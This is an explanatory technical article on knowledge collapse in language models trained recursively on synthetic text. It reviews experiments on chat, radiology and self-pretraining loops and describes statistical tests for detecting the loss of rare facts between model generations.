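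A general collapse looks unlikely, because the developers of the most capable models can keep old human text, collect more of it and choose their synthetic data carefully. There is also no sign of one in AA-Omniscience scores, which have risen despite routine training on synthetic data. But those scores cover only the facts in the test, and most facts as obscure as Helvig's bridge aren't in any test.

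Curation also protects some kinds of knowledge better than others. Automatic checks work well for mathematics and computer code, so a developer can produce as much of either as training requires. But text generated to teach mathematics or clear writing will probably never mention Marta Helvig. As such text takes up more of the training data, the share devoted to obscure facts shrinks, even if every synthetic sentence is true.

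## Experiments that followed facts and fluency over generations

If the theory is right, a series of models trained on one another's outputs should lose rare facts well before it loses grammar. Testing this requires measuring both at every generation. Many experiments on model collapse tracked only perplexity or text variety, but three others also tested whether the models still gave correct answers or reports. One used a small chat model, one used medical models, and one used two larger models that continued pretraining on their own text.

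### Wrong answers in the right format

Keisha, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge Collapse in LLMs*, define knowledge collapse as a process in which factual accuracy falls while the text stays fluent on the surface. To look for it, they took Gemma 3 1B, a small chat model from Google, and 8,000 blocks of Wikipedia text from a dataset called WikiText-2, each 64 tokens long. Every training generation had three steps:

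1. Keep some of the blocks, and have the current model write a 64-token continuation of each of the others. The synthetic share of the training text was 25%, 50% or 100%.
2. Fine-tune on the mixture for half an epoch, which is half a pass through the text.
3. Test the new model on human-written Wikipedia text and on 500 questions from MMLU, a well-known multiple-choice benchmark. There were 100 questions each on global facts, world religions, geography, US history and world history.

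They continued for up to 15 generations and divided the decline into stages:

| Stage | Accuracy | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| A, knowledge preservation | Holds up | The model follows the instructions |
| B, knowledge collapse | Falls | The model still answers in the required format |
| C, instruction-following collapse | Near chance (28% or less) | The answers become incoherent |

With 25% synthetic text, the models reached stage B only in later generations. With 50% they reached it about halfway through, and with 100% they reached it early and went on to stage C.

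Stage B is the dangerous one, because the answers still look normal. One question is based on a passage about the conquistador Hernán Cortés and asks about Spanish motives in the Americas. The right option is "Expanding territories under Spanish control", and the models' usual mistake was "Escaping oppression at home". The table gives each answer with the probability that the model assigned to it:

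| Generation | 25% synthetic | 50% synthetic | 100% synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Right (0.999) | Right (0.999) | Wrong (0.907) |
| 4 | Right (0.945) | Wrong (0.928) | Incoherent (0.078) |
| 6 | Wrong (0.936) | Wrong (0.979) | Incoherent (0.013) |
| 10 | Wrong (0.982) | Wrong (0.927) | Gibberish (0.002) |
| 12 | Wrong (0.957) | Wrong (0.928) | Gibberish (0.006) |

In the 25% run, the model answered correctly at generation 4 and added that the passage "explicitly states" the answer. At generation 6 it used almost the same phrase to support the wrong answer. A user could not have spotted the error from the wording or the probability. The 100% column has a problem, though, because generation 0 is the unmodified model and its answer should be the same in all three runs.

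Other sample answers make it less clear that a fact had disappeared. When asked for another name for mudras, the hand gestures in Buddhist art, one series of models was right at generation 0, wrong at generation 2, right at generations 4, 6 and 8, and wrong again at generation 10. A series that recovers an answer had probably not lost it, and its preference between two options may just have been drifting.

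The text was also less fluent in stage B than the definition suggests. Keisha and colleagues identify this stage by whether the model keeps to the task's format, which is a much weaker requirement than natural, coherent prose. They also ran a gibberish classifier on the models' free writing, and its scores got worse at every share of synthetic data. In the run with 100% synthetic data, a sample from generation 5 is still a smooth passage about a naval port. By generation 8 the text repeats "the neighboring kingdoms of the neighboring kingdoms", and by generation 15 it is fragments and symbols.

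### The effect of the prompt

In a second experiment, Keisha and colleagues tested models trained on 50% synthetic text on the US history questions in three formats. The zero-shot prompt gave the question and four lettered options. The few-shot prompt put three solved examples before the question. The short-answer prompt dropped the letters and asked for a short answer.

Accuracy collapsed by generation 6 with the few-shot prompt, but lasted until about generation 7 with the zero-shot prompt and generation 8 with the short-answer prompt. The models were the same in each case, so at generation 6 they must still have had some knowledge that the few-shot test did not detect. Part of the apparent knowledge collapse was a growing inability to handle a particular prompt. A test that used only one format would have dated the loss of knowledge up to two generations too early.

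The short-answer prompt was meant to isolate what the model remembers, but it still listed the options, so it tested choosing rather than recall. In one example, the model has to say which president would share Calvin Coolidge's sentiments, and the options are Franklin D. Roosevelt, Lyndon B. Johnson, Ronald Reagan and Barack Obama. This question, like the one about Cortés, also comes with a passage to read, so a wrong answer might reflect poorer reading instead of a lost fact.

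An appendix gives mean accuracies of 0.72 for short-answer prompts, 0.58 for zero-shot and 0.41 for few-shot. But the scale on the plot of the same experiment runs only from 0.05 to 0.35, so at least one set of figures must be wrong. The three formats rank in the same order in both places, and that order is probably more reliable than either set.

A larger gap in the evidence is that Keisha and colleagues reported no control run without synthetic text. Gemma 3 1B is a chat model, and repeated training on chopped-up Wikipedia articles might have weakened its ability to answer questions even if people had written every word. *Epidemiology of Model Collapse* (2026) included such a control in a similar loop. After eight generations of training on human text alone, perplexity had barely changed (33.52 to 33.47), whereas on fully synthetic text it rose to 126.92. This suggests that repeated training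 alone does not raise perplexity, but the control did not test question answering. The best evidence that synthetic text mattered in Keisha and colleagues' experiment is that the decline came earlier when there was more of it.

The researchers also tested a remedy: training on Wikipedia passages chosen for their relevance to world religions. Accuracy on the world religions questions then fell by 0.00054 per generation, compared with 0.00837 when they trained on general text, which they describe as a 15-fold improvement. On 100 questions over 15 generations, those rates amount to losing about one correct answer instead of about thirteen. The gain may well be real, but the training text was selected to resemble the test, and the benefit did not carry over to other subjects.

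### A score that rose on gibberish

The entailment score, one of the automatic measures, improved when the models had stopped making sense. This score is a separate model's estimate of the probability that the reference answer implies the tested model's answer. For example, if the reference answer is that Marta Helvig designed her first bridge in 1958, "her first bridge dates from 1958" should score high and "1962" should score low.

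This score fell steadily at synthetic shares of 25% and 50%, but at 100% it rose again in the late generations, when the outputs were gibberish. Keisha and colleagues call this an "entailment illusion" and suggest that long gibberish happened to share words with the reference answers. They did not test this explanation, but it seems likely, since models that judge entailment are trained on real sentences and may behave unpredictably on anything else.

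Perplexity could mislead in the same run. Keisha and colleagues measured it on the model's own writing, and it was stable from generation 5 to generation 10 even as the writing went from a smooth paragraph to repeated phrases. The model could easily predict its own repetition, so perplexity did not reflect the decline. By contrast, a separate grader, Gemini 1.5 Flash, gave the answers the lowest possible scores from about generation 5.

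### X-ray reports that left out the disease

He, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability*, studied what could happen if hospitals trained models on records that earlier models had written. In one experiment, a model wrote reports on 9,781 chest X-rays. The first version was trained on radiologists' reports. Each later version was trained afresh from the original model, using the same real images but only the previous version's reports. Labels for each image recorded which diseases were present.

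| Measure | First version | After four more generations |
|---|---|---|
| Reports that were not duplicates | 96.2% | 0.9% |
| Distinct words across all reports | 8,186 | 94 |
| Mean length | About 68 words | About 68 words |
| Critical findings detected | 80% | 8% |
| False reassurance | 13.3% | 40.3% |
| Reports with invented content | About 20% | About 20% |

The detection rate is an average over five serious findings, including pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) and pleural effusion (fluid around the lung). False reassurance means that a report listed nothing acute when the X-ray showed a serious problem. He and colleagues describe the final rate of false reassurance as four in ten reports, which suggests that they counted it as a share of all reports, including those on patients with nothing serious. If so, the rate among patients who did have a serious finding was higher.

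A single late report might still read well, but together the late reports used only 94 different words. They had become a few stock texts that the model attached to almost any image. Their steady length is not evidence of fluency, because the researchers set the software to write between 80 and 120 tokens per report. The software also searched for highly probable reports instead of sampling at random, which favours the most typical text and probably sped up the loss of variety.

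The model's two main parts were an image encoder and the language model Llama 2 7B. Training changed only the encoder and its connection to Llama 2, so it can't have erased the word "effusion" from Llama 2. The link between detecting an effusion and reporting one failed, which isn't a loss of stored knowledge in the usual sense. The experiment is therefore good evidence about reports based on an image, but weaker evidence about facts that a model has to store, like the date of Helvig's bridge.

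Some of the published figures conflict:

- The composite safety score fell by either 55% or 70%. It is the average of the detection rate, the share of reports free of invented content, and a measure of usefulness. It started at 0.843, so a fall of 70% would leave 0.25. But if 80% of reports were free of invented content, that part alone contributes 0.27. The smaller fall, to 0.381, is the one that fits.
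- The detection of pneumothorax either fell from 82% to 30% or rose from 34.2% to 95.2%. If 95% of reports had really claimed a collapsed lung, the rate of invented content could hardly have stayed at 20%.
- The share of reports that called the X-ray normal started at either 60% or 40.1%, although both versions end at about 95%.

A stock phrase might explain the strange pneumothorax results, though this is a guess. Normal reports often say something like "no focal consolidation, pleural effusion or pneumothorax". The program that searched for findings checked for words like "no" only in the 30 characters before each keyword, so it would have missed this one and counted a collapsed lung. That would also explain why pneumothorax seemed to hold up better than the other findings.

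### Why counting false claims misses an omission

The rate of invented content stayed at about 20% while detection of serious findings fell from 80% to 8%. A hospital that monitored only invented findings would have missed the decline. To see how the different measures respond, suppose an X-ray shows an effusion, an enlarged heart and a collapsed lung, with normal ribs and spine.

| Report | Invented findings | Claim precision | Claim recall |
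|---|---|---|---|
| There is an effusion. The heart is enlarged. A lung has collapsed. A rib is broken. | 1 | 3 of 4 | 3 of 3 |
| The heart is enlarged. The ribs are intact. The spine is normal. | 0 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| There are no acute findings. | 0 | 0 of 1 | 0 of 3 |

Ranking the reports by their number of invented findings puts the top report last, even though it is the only one that mentions the collapsed lung. Claim precision handles the bottom report better, because it counts "no acute findings" as a false claim if the checking program extracts it. But the middle report gets a perfect precision score because it contains no false claims, even though it leaves out two serious problems.

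Only claim recall catches both failures. He and colleagues could check for omissions because the images came with labels. A tester who follows biographies over several generations would need a list of facts for each person. Without one, the tester could miss that a later model had stopped mentioning Helvig's first bridge. The model's claim precision might even rise, because it could no longer get the bridge's date wrong.

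The theory of model collapse also predicts omission. If a fact drops out of the training text, a model free to choose its subject may write about something else.

### Medical text without images

He and colleagues ran the same kind of loop on only written records. The table shows results for GPT-2, a small model from 2019, on 790 clinical notes. Coherence measures how closely neighbouring sentences are related in topic.

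| Measure | Baseline | Generation 1 | Generation 2 | Generation 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct tokens | 18,970 | 18,258 | 10,988 | 5,850 |
| Distinct medical terms | 656 | 464 | 379 | 222 |
| Coherence | 0.060 | 0.022 | 0.017 | 0.010 |
| Perplexity on real notes | 17 | 81 | 214 | 787 |

In the first generation, the notes lost 29% of their medical terms but only 4% of their overall vocabulary, roughly as the theory predicts, since many medical terms are rare. By the second generation, both had fallen by 42%. However, coherence dropped by almost two-thirds in the first generation, so the writing got worse at least as quickly as the medical content. Part of that first drop may reflect the ordinary difference between human notes and GPT-2's output, because the baseline for the text measures is real notes.

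A larger model, Qwen3-8B, behaved differently on 1,000 records of glaucoma patients. Its vocabulary more than tripled, from 11,195 to 37,456 words, while its use of the terms that distinguish one type of glaucoma from another fell by 78.5%. Many of the new words were irrelevant to the patients. Treating a large vocabulary as a sign of health would therefore have misled a tester about Qwen3-8B, though not about GPT-2.

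Two physicians also edited 100 discharge summaries until they were fit for use, without knowing which model generation wrote each one. They changed 56.8% of the text from the model trained on real summaries, 65.4% from the next model, and an average of 87.6% from the two after that. This supports the claim that the summaries became less useful. It can't show whether the facts or the fluency deteriorated first, because the physicians corrected errors, restored missing information and improved the flow all in the same edit.

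### Pretraining on a model's own text

Both of those studies fine-tuned models on fairly small collections of text. *Demystifying Mixed Outcomes of Self-Training* (Nakamura, Kiyomaru and colleagues, 2026) came closer to ordinary pretraining. It used the 7-billion- and 13-billion-parameter versions of OLMo-2, a family of open models whose pretraining text is public. In each of three rounds, the current model generated a billion tokens and was then pretrained further on them.

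The researchers varied the prompt for each text, giving the model nothing, the first 3 tokens or the first 64 tokens of a passage sampled from the original pretraining text. After each round, they measured the model's perplexity on that original text and its scores on six benchmarks. Of these, Natural Questions, a set of questions people typed into Google, comes closest to testing remembered facts. MMLU also covers facts but supplies answer options, and DROP tests reading and reasoning about a given paragraph.

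The table gives the change from the original model to the end of round 3. Scores are in percentage points.

| Model and prefix | MMLU | Natural Questions | DROP | Average of six | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, none | −0.4 | −3.0 | −1.8 | −1.3 | +7.2% |
| 7B, 3 tokens | −1.2 | −1.5 | −0.7 | −1.5 | +8.6% |
| 7B, 64 tokens | −0.7 | −1.2 | −1.4 | −0.9 | +8.8% |
| 13B, none | −1.5 | −1.5 | −2.7 | −1.7 | +6.6% |
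| 13B, 3 tokens | −2.0 | −1.6 | −3.0 | −2.2 | +4.8% |
| 13B, 64 tokens | −1.1 | −2.5 | −1.4 | −1.7 | +5.3% |

The top row looks most like knowledge collapse. The 7B model's score on Natural Questions fell by about a tenth, from 29.0 to 26.0, while its MMLU score hardly changed. This would make sense if the model could still pick the right answer from four options after it had become less able to produce one. Muhlgay and colleagues found a similar gap: a model can assign a higher probability to a true sentence than to false alternatives and still be unlikely to write it. But the pattern is inconsistent across the six runs. The Natural Questions score fell more than the MMLU score in four runs, by the same amount in one and by less in the other, and the reading test score sometimes fell the most.

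Some of these changes are also close in size to the noise. The paper seems to report the 7B model's first round with no prefix twice, with a Natural Questions score of 28.3 in one place and 29.0 in another. That 0.7-point difference is as large as many of the changes from one round to the next.

Perplexity was no more dependable. For the 13B model with no prefix, it improved from 9.607 to 9.316 after one round, although the average benchmark score fell from 65.3 to 64.5. In a separate comparison that seems to involve the same two models, perplexity got slightly worse, from 10.500 to 10.603, so the improvement may have been a measurement artifact.

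Nakamura and colleagues also tried filtering the generated text by perplexity, which does not measure whether text is true. For one round, they had the 7B model write three billion tokens and kept the third with the lowest, middle or highest perplexity. With the lowest or middle third, the average score returned to within 0.1 points of the original 59.9, compared with 59.5 without a filter. But the Natural Questions score stayed below its starting value with all three filters, and perplexity on the original text was slightly worse with a filter than without one.

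*When AI Reviews Its Own Code* (2026) likewise found that filters changed the size of the decline but did not prevent it. After five rounds of training on their own programs, models from four families all scored below their starting level on two coding benchmarks, whichever review method selected the programs.

To check that the synthetic text was the cause, Nakamura and colleagues continued pretraining the same models on a billion tokens from existing training collections instead. The 7B model then improved on every benchmark, which supports their explanation. The 13B model gave less clear support, because its average score did not change and its MMLU score fell by 4.3 points, more than in any of the synthetic runs. Another control row looks like an error, because the 7B model's DROP score rises from 40.7 to 59.8 after more training on a collection it had already used.

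They conclude that model collapse is inherent in this kind of naive self-training, and that the self-improvement reported in some studies comes from the human design of the process. The evidence supports a small, fairly general decline. This counts as collapse only under the mildest definition that Schaeffer and colleagues collected, a rise in average error of any size.

### Which measures moved first

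None of the three studies shows a model losing facts while its prose stayed as good as before. In Keisha and colleagues' runs that included some human text, the models became less accurate while still answering in the right format, but their free writing also got worse over the same generations. In the X-ray experiment, vocabulary and detection both collapsed.

In Nakamura and colleagues' study, the judged quality of the text changed much more than the benchmark scores. They had GPT-4o compare samples of the synthetic text with samples of the original training text. For the 7B model with no prefix, GPT-4o preferred the synthetic text in 10.8% of pairs in the first round and 1.4% in the third. The instructions asked GPT-4o to consider clarity, coherence, naturalness and factuality together, so its verdicts don't show which of them got worse. The result therefore can't establish that the prose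 declined before the facts, which would be the reverse of knowledge collapse.

The measures that gave false comfort are clearer:

| Measure | What it did | What was happening |
|---|---|---|
| Answers in the right format | Continued | Accuracy fell |
| Perplexity on the model's own text | Stayed stable | The text became repetitive |
| Entailment score | Rose late | The answers were gibberish |
| Vocabulary size (Qwen3-8B) | Tripled | Diagnostic terms disappeared |
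| Report length | Stayed the same | The reports became nearly identical |
| Rate of invented content | Stayed the same | Serious findings went unreported |

A fair test of knowledge collapse would score fluency separately from truth, as Anand and colleagues did by prompting the scorer to ignore false claims. None of the three studies did this. They used format, vocabulary, length, coherence between sentences and general quality as substitutes for fluency, and these measures often gave conflicting results.

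### How close the loops are to real training

The three loops differ from one another as much as they differ from commercial practice:

| | Keisha and colleagues | He and colleagues, X-rays | Nakamura and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest model | 1 billion parameters | 7 billion, with the language model frozen | 13 billion parameters |
| Training text per generation | About half a million tokens | Up to 9,781 reports | 1 billion tokens |
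| Human text after the start | 75%, 50% or none | None, but real images | None |
| Each generation starts from | Unclear | The original model | The previous model |

Nakamura and colleagues used the most realistic models and quantities of text, and they found the mildest decline. Still, they added only three billion synthetic tokens to an existing model's training, which is very few compared with the trillions used in pretraining. Their test was harsher than normal practice in one respect, because developers choose their synthetic text carefully and mix it with human text.

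That mixing greatly lowered perplexity in a separate experiment, in which He and colleagues trained GPT-2 on radiology reports for four generations. The model's perplexity on real text reached 211.5 with no real reports, but was 8.2 when a quarter of the reports in each generation were real. In *Can Generative Artificial Intelligence Survive Data Contamination?* (2026), a model of similar size kept improving over generations when only 10% of its training text was real. But low perplexity does not rule out other losses. With a quarter of real reports, He and colleagues' model wrote with a vocabulary of only 43 words, fewer than the 62 it used with no real reports.

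Starting each generation from the original model or from the previous one also matters. Le (2026), in *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?*, tested both with a small model, OPT-125m, and 2,000 invented people, each of whom lived in one of 50 cities. Because the people were invented, the original model could not know where they lived. Le measured how often the model named the right city, averaged over generations 6 to 10:

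| Human-written share of the text | Start from the original model | Start from the previous model |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11% | 36% |
| 30% | 19% | 65% |
| 50% | 32% | 81% |

A series trained only on new human-written text scored 55%. Models that started from their predecessors could score higher, because each one added to what its predecessor had learned. He and colleagues restarted from the original model to separate the effect of bad data from the effect of repeated training, which is sensible for an experiment. But Le's results suggest that if a hospital kept updating one model, that model might lose facts more slowly.

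Restarting has an advantage when the original model already has the knowledge. When Le used real research abstracts instead of invented facts, the models that started from their predecessors became worse at predicting rare words than those that restarted. Inherited knowledge can also go out of date. In a version where each person had a 40% chance of moving between generations and 30% of the text was new, the models that inherited their weights named a former city for 21% of the people, compared with 8% for the restarted models. Those outdated answers are fluent and were once true, so a tester with an old answer key would mark them correct.

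The speed of a collapse can depend on software settings unrelated to the data. *Break Step* (Liu and Han, 2026) found that vLLM, a popular program for running language models, gives every text in a batch the same random numbers if the user sets a single seed (the number that starts the random sequence). If the seed stays the same in each generation, sampling favors the same words every time and training reinforces them. After three generations with a repeated seed, the share of distinct four-word sequences in one small model's text fell from 98% to 15%. When each text had its own seed, the share stayed above 99%.

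Without the repeated seed, however, three of the eight models that Liu and Han tested became incoherent even though their diversity scores stayed high. Keisha and colleagues also generated text with fixed seeds, but they used a different library, Hugging Face Transformers. According to Liu and Han, its text generator keeps the texts in a batch independent of each other, so shared random numbers probably don't explain the repetition in the 100% run.

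## Detecting a decline between model generations

In the experiments on recursive training, changes in format, length or variety often looked like a loss of facts, or hid a real one. A tester can avoid much of this by giving every model in a series the same questions and scoring the rarest facts separately, since models should lose those first. The warning sign of knowledge collapse is a drop in accuracy on rare facts while the text stays fluent.

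### Building the panel

A panel is a fixed set of questions that the tester puts to every model. Building and using one takes five steps:

1. Choose facts that cannot change and that were public before the earliest model's training text ends. The year of Marta Helvig's first bridge qualifies, but the name of Kristiansund's current mayor does not.
2. Sort the facts by how often the original human-written text mentions them. For an open model, a program can count the mentions in the training text. For a closed one, the tester needs a rougher guide, such as the number of web pages that mention the fact.
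3. Ask about each fact in three ways: a short question that allows "I don't know", the same question with a guess required, and a request for a longer text in which the fact ought to appear.
4. Use the same prompts, settings, software and grader for every model, and run the older models again instead of copying their old scores.
5. For every fact and model, record whether the short answers were right, wrong or refusals, whether the long answer included the fact, and how fluent the long answer was. The fluency scorer should ignore truth.

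For the date of Helvig's bridge, the records of two models might look like this:

| Test | Earlier model | Later model |
|---|---|---|
| Short question, free to abstain | 1958 | "I don't know" |
| Short question, guess required | 1958 | 1962 |
| Biography | Gives the date as 1958 | Leaves out the date |
| Fluency of the biography, out of 5 | 4.6 | 4.6 |

Counting false claims in the biographies would have missed this change. The later model's wrong guess suggests that it lacks the date and isn't just answering cautiously. But one fact is weak evidence, because the earlier model may have guessed 1958 by luck.

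Common facts serve as a comparison group. In the simple sampling model, facts with fewer copies disappear sooner, so a real decline of this kind should be steepest among the rarest facts. If accuracy on common facts falls just as much, the cause is more likely a general problem, such as a prompt that the later model handles badly.

The rare facts can't be too rare, because a model can only lose what it could recall. The tester can first try the earlier model on a separate set of facts to see how rare a fact can be before the model recalls almost none of that kind. This is safer than keeping only the questions that the earlier model got right, because some of those answers will be lucky guesses. Even the same model would score lower on those questions the second time, and the tester would record a decline that never happened.

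Several combinations of results are possible, and only one matches knowledge collapse:

| Rare facts | Common facts | Fluency | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worse, even when the model must guess | Steady | Steady | Possible knowledge collapse |
| Worse only when the model may abstain | Steady or slightly worse | Steady | More caution |
| Worse | Equally worse | Steady | A problem with the prompt, software or grader, or a general loss of ability |
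| Worse | Worse | Worse | General decline |
| Steady | Steady | Worse | Poorer writing |

"Steady" fluency also needs a definition. Finding no difference doesn't show that fluency stayed the same, since a small test may miss a real change. The tester should set a margin in advance, such as 0.2 points on a five-point scale, and check that the plausible range for the difference lies within it. The margin shouldn't be too narrow, because Kochelka and colleagues' results suggest that fluency scorers may react slightly to false content.

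### Counting only the disagreements

Suppose the earlier model gets 60.0% of the panel right and the later one 59.5%. Both models answered the same questions, so a test of whether the drop is more than noise shouldn't treat the two percentages as if they came from separate samples. On most of the questions, both models were right or both were wrong, which gives no evidence about which model is better.

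Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Get Significantly Worse*, a paper from the ICLR machine-learning conference, adapt a method that the statistician Quinn McNemar published in 1947. It starts by sorting the questions into four groups:

| | Later model right | Later model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Earlier model right** | Both know it | $b$ losses |
| **Earlier model wrong** | $c$ gains | Neither knows it |

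Only the losses and gains count. If the two models are equally accurate, each disagreement is as likely to be a loss as a gain, like a coin toss. The exact one-sided McNemar test asks how often $b + c$ fair coin tosses would give at least $b$ heads:

$$\text{p-value} = \sum_{k=b}^{b+c} \binom{b+c}{k} \frac{1}{2^{b+c}}.$$

With ten losses and two gains, for example, the sum is $(66 + 12 + 1)/4096$, or 1.9%. At the usual 5% level, the tester would conclude that the later model is worse. The result would be the same whether the panel had 100 questions or 10,000. The test is one-sided, meaning that it checks only for declines, which makes it more sensitive to them.

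Kübler and colleagues calculate that comparing two models' separate percentages overstates the uncertainty of the difference by a factor of about 2.2 when the models are right about half the time and disagree on 10% of questions.

They built the test to find out whether compressing a model harms it. Compression stores or processes a model's numbers less precisely so that it runs faster or more cheaply. The researchers ran several versions of Llama 3.1 8B on 25,282 benchmark questions:

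| Version compared with the original | Losses | Gains | Change in accuracy | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit weights and activations | 1,095 | 1,106 | +0.04 points | 0.60 |
| 8-bit attention memory | 1,241 | 1,042 | −0.79 points | 0.00002 |
| 4-bit weights | 1,816 | 1,378 | −1.73 points | Almost zero |

The top two versions each disagreed with the original on around 9% of questions, but only the one with compressed attention memory got worse. The number of changed answers is therefore a poor measure of decline, which occurs only when a version loses more correct answers than it gains.

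Some of a model's answers change between runs even if the model stays the same. When Kübler and colleagues reran the original Llama model with the same command, the verdict changed on 1.3% of questions. Running it on different hardware changed 2.7% of verdicts. Tiny rounding differences caused the changes in both cases, and the test correctly detected no decline. Random sampling causes many more changes. When the researchers added a moderate amount of randomness, about 20% of verdicts on one benchmark changed in each run.

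This matters because developers often recommend some randomness for models that reason before answering. Artificial Analysis normally runs such models at a sampling temperature of 0.6, twice the setting in that trial, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. A tester can reduce this noise by asking each question several times and averaging the results.

Kübler and colleagues provide a permutation test for scores that aren't simply right or wrong, such as averages and fluency scores. A paired permutation test randomly swaps or keeps the two models' scores on each question, and repeats this thousands of times to see how often chance alone produces a difference as large as the real one.

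The tests also assume that the questions are independent. Five facts from the same obituary may disappear together, so 500 facts about 100 people carry less information than 500 facts about 500 people.

### How small a fall can the test detect?

The chance that a test detects a real decline is its power. Kübler and colleagues give an approximate formula:

$$\text{power} = 1 - \Phi\left(t - \sqrt{\frac{N}{p}}\; d\right),$$

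where

- $N$ is the number of questions,
- $p$ is the share of questions on which the two models disagree,
- $d$ is the true fall in accuracy, so 5 points is 0.05,
- $t$ is the threshold for raising an alarm, which is 1.645 at the 5% level, and
- $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable (a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1) is below $z$.

Suppose that a panel of 5,000 questions includes 500 about rare facts. From one generation to the next, accuracy on the rare facts falls by 5 points and nothing else changes. Accuracy on the whole panel then falls by only half a point. Assume that the models disagree on 10% of the whole panel and on 20% of the rare facts:

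| | Whole panel | Rare facts alone |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, $N$ | 5,000 | 500 |
| Share with disagreement, $p$ | 10% | 20% |
| Fall in accuracy, $d$ | 0.5 points | 5 points |
| Number of disagreements | 500 | 100 |
| $\sqrt{N/p} \times d$ | 1.12 | 2.50 |
| Chance of detecting the fall | 30% | 80% |

The test is far more likely to find the decline if it uses only the rare facts, which are a tenth of the data. In both columns, the later model has lost 25 more facts than it gained. The models disagree on 500 facts in the whole panel, so the difference between losses and gains typically varies by about 22 (the square root of 500) through chance alone. The 400 disagreements outside the rare facts add only noise. Among the rare facts, the difference varies by about 10, so a net loss of 25 stands out.

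Kübler and colleagues saw the same dilution in simulations with up to 20 tasks. When only one task had got worse, adding unaffected tasks made the decline harder to find in the pooled results. Pooling worked best when every task had got slightly worse.

The 20% in this example may be too low for real generations. Apart from one faulty run, the compressed models in the study disagreed with their originals on 3% to 21% of questions, and each was derived from its original. A new generation has usually learned from different text, often at a different size, so it will disagree with its predecessor on more questions. The power to detect the same 5-point fall then drops:

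| Disagreement on rare facts | Power with 500 questions | Questions needed for 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 97% | About 250 |
| 20% | 80% | About 500 |
| 30% | 65% | About 740 |
| 40% | 55% | About 990 |

Testers can save money when checking a compressed model by dropping questions whose answers are unlikely to change. Kübler and colleagues found such questions by running the original model ten times with some randomness. Removing the questions that gave the same result every time nearly halved a large benchmark, and the remaining questions still included 86% of the disagreements between the original model and its 4-bit version. This method seems riskier for comparing model generations. A later model could lose a fact that the earlier one got right in all ten runs, and a tester who had dropped that question would miss the decline.

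A test that compares only neighbouring models can also miss a slow decline. If accuracy on the rare facts fell by one point per generation and neighbouring models disagreed on 20% of questions, each comparison would have about a 13% chance of detecting the fall. Comparing the original with the model five generations later would test for the full 5-point fall. Those two models would probably disagree on more questions, but even at 40% disagreement, the chance of detecting the fall would be 55%.

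When the test finds no statistically significant decline, the tester should report the range of changes compatible with the result. For example, if the two models are tested on 500 rare facts and disagree on 20% of them, the standard error of the difference is 2 points. An observed fall of 2 points would not be statistically significant, but the true change could plausibly be anywhere from a gain of about 2 points to a fall of about 6.

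### Testing several groups

A tester who divides the panel into five groups by rarity and tests each at the 5% level has five chances of a false alarm. If nothing has changed, the probability of at least one is

$$1 - 0.95^5 \approx 23\%.$$

The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% significance level by the number of tests, so each group is tested at 1%. The threshold $t$ rises from 1.645 to 2.326, and the power to detect the 5-point fall among 500 rare facts drops from 80% to 57%. Getting back to 80% would take about 800 rare facts.

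Kübler and colleagues offer an alternative that they call the max drop test. It takes the group with the largest fall relative to its expected noise, then simulates fair coin tosses for all the groups to estimate how often the largest fall would be that big by chance. They also use Fisher's method, which combines the groups' separate p-values and works reasonably well whether one group has declined or all of them.

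The theory of knowledge collapse predicts that the fall should appear in the rare group, so the tester can choose that group for the main test before seeing any results. The main test then keeps its 5% level and 80% power, and the correction applies only to the other groups. Choosing the group afterwards because it showed the biggest fall would raise the false alarm rate again. Testing after every generation also adds chances of a false alarm, so the tester should decide in advance how many comparisons to make.

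### What else can lower a score

McNemar's test can show that a score fell by more than chance would likely explain, but not that the newer model contains less knowledge, because several ordinary changes between releases could cause the same fall.

A model that declines to answer more often than its predecessor gives fewer right answers, even if it is just as accurate when required to guess. The tester should therefore also apply McNemar's test to the answers given when the models were instructed to guess, and check that they followed the instruction.

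**A later knowledge cutoff.** The cutoff is the date at which a model's training text ends. A newer model may give an up-to-date answer that an old answer key marks wrong. A later cutoff can also hide a decline, and this error is harder to notice. If someone publishes a biography of Marta Helvig between the two cutoffs, the newer model can learn the date of her bridge from it, and that gain could offset the loss of another fact. Testers can keep the answer key from going out of date by using facts that don't change, but they should also check which of those facts have received new coverage.

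In Keisha and colleagues' experiment, the same models seemed to lose their knowledge up to two generations earlier with one prompt than with another. Software can affect scores much more. In the study of compression, a 4-bit version of Llama 3.3 70B scored 17.7%, compared with 57.2% for the original. The drop was far too large to be explained by chance, but it was much smaller when Kübler and colleagues ran the same version in another program, which pointed to a bug in the first program.

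Such errors also appear in published results. In September 2026, OpenAI corrected the health scores in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a report on the model's safety tests, because it had misconfigured the tests. A tester should read some of the failed answers before concluding that a model has lost any knowledge.

Benchmark designers often remove questions that have become too easy. When Artificial Analysis did this in version 1.1 of AA-Omniscience, most models' scores fell, which the company attributes to the change in questions rather than a decline in the models. Suppose a model answers 3,600 of 6,000 questions correctly, or 60%. If the designers remove 1,000 easy questions, of which it got 950 right, its accuracy falls to 2,650 out of 5,000, or 53%. Someone who compares an old model's score on the original version with a new model's score on the revised one could mistake this drop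 for a loss of knowledge. Comparing the two models only on questions that both have answered avoids this error.

Graders also change. In August 2026, Artificial Analysis replaced the model that grades AA-Omniscience and republished results for all models because the change shifted scores slightly (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

### What successive releases show

A well-known rise in false answers between releases came in April 2025, when OpenAI published OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini System Card* (2025). One of the tests was PersonQA, a set of questions about people based on publicly available facts. OpenAI compared the two new models with the earlier o1:

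| Model | Right | Hallucinated | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 47% | 16% | 37% |
| o3 | 59% | 33% | 8% |
| o4-mini | 36% | 48% | 16% |

The last column is what remains if the other two are shares of all questions, and it probably consists mostly of refusals. (The system card describes PersonQA as a test of accuracy on attempted answers, but then the two published rates should add up to 100%.)

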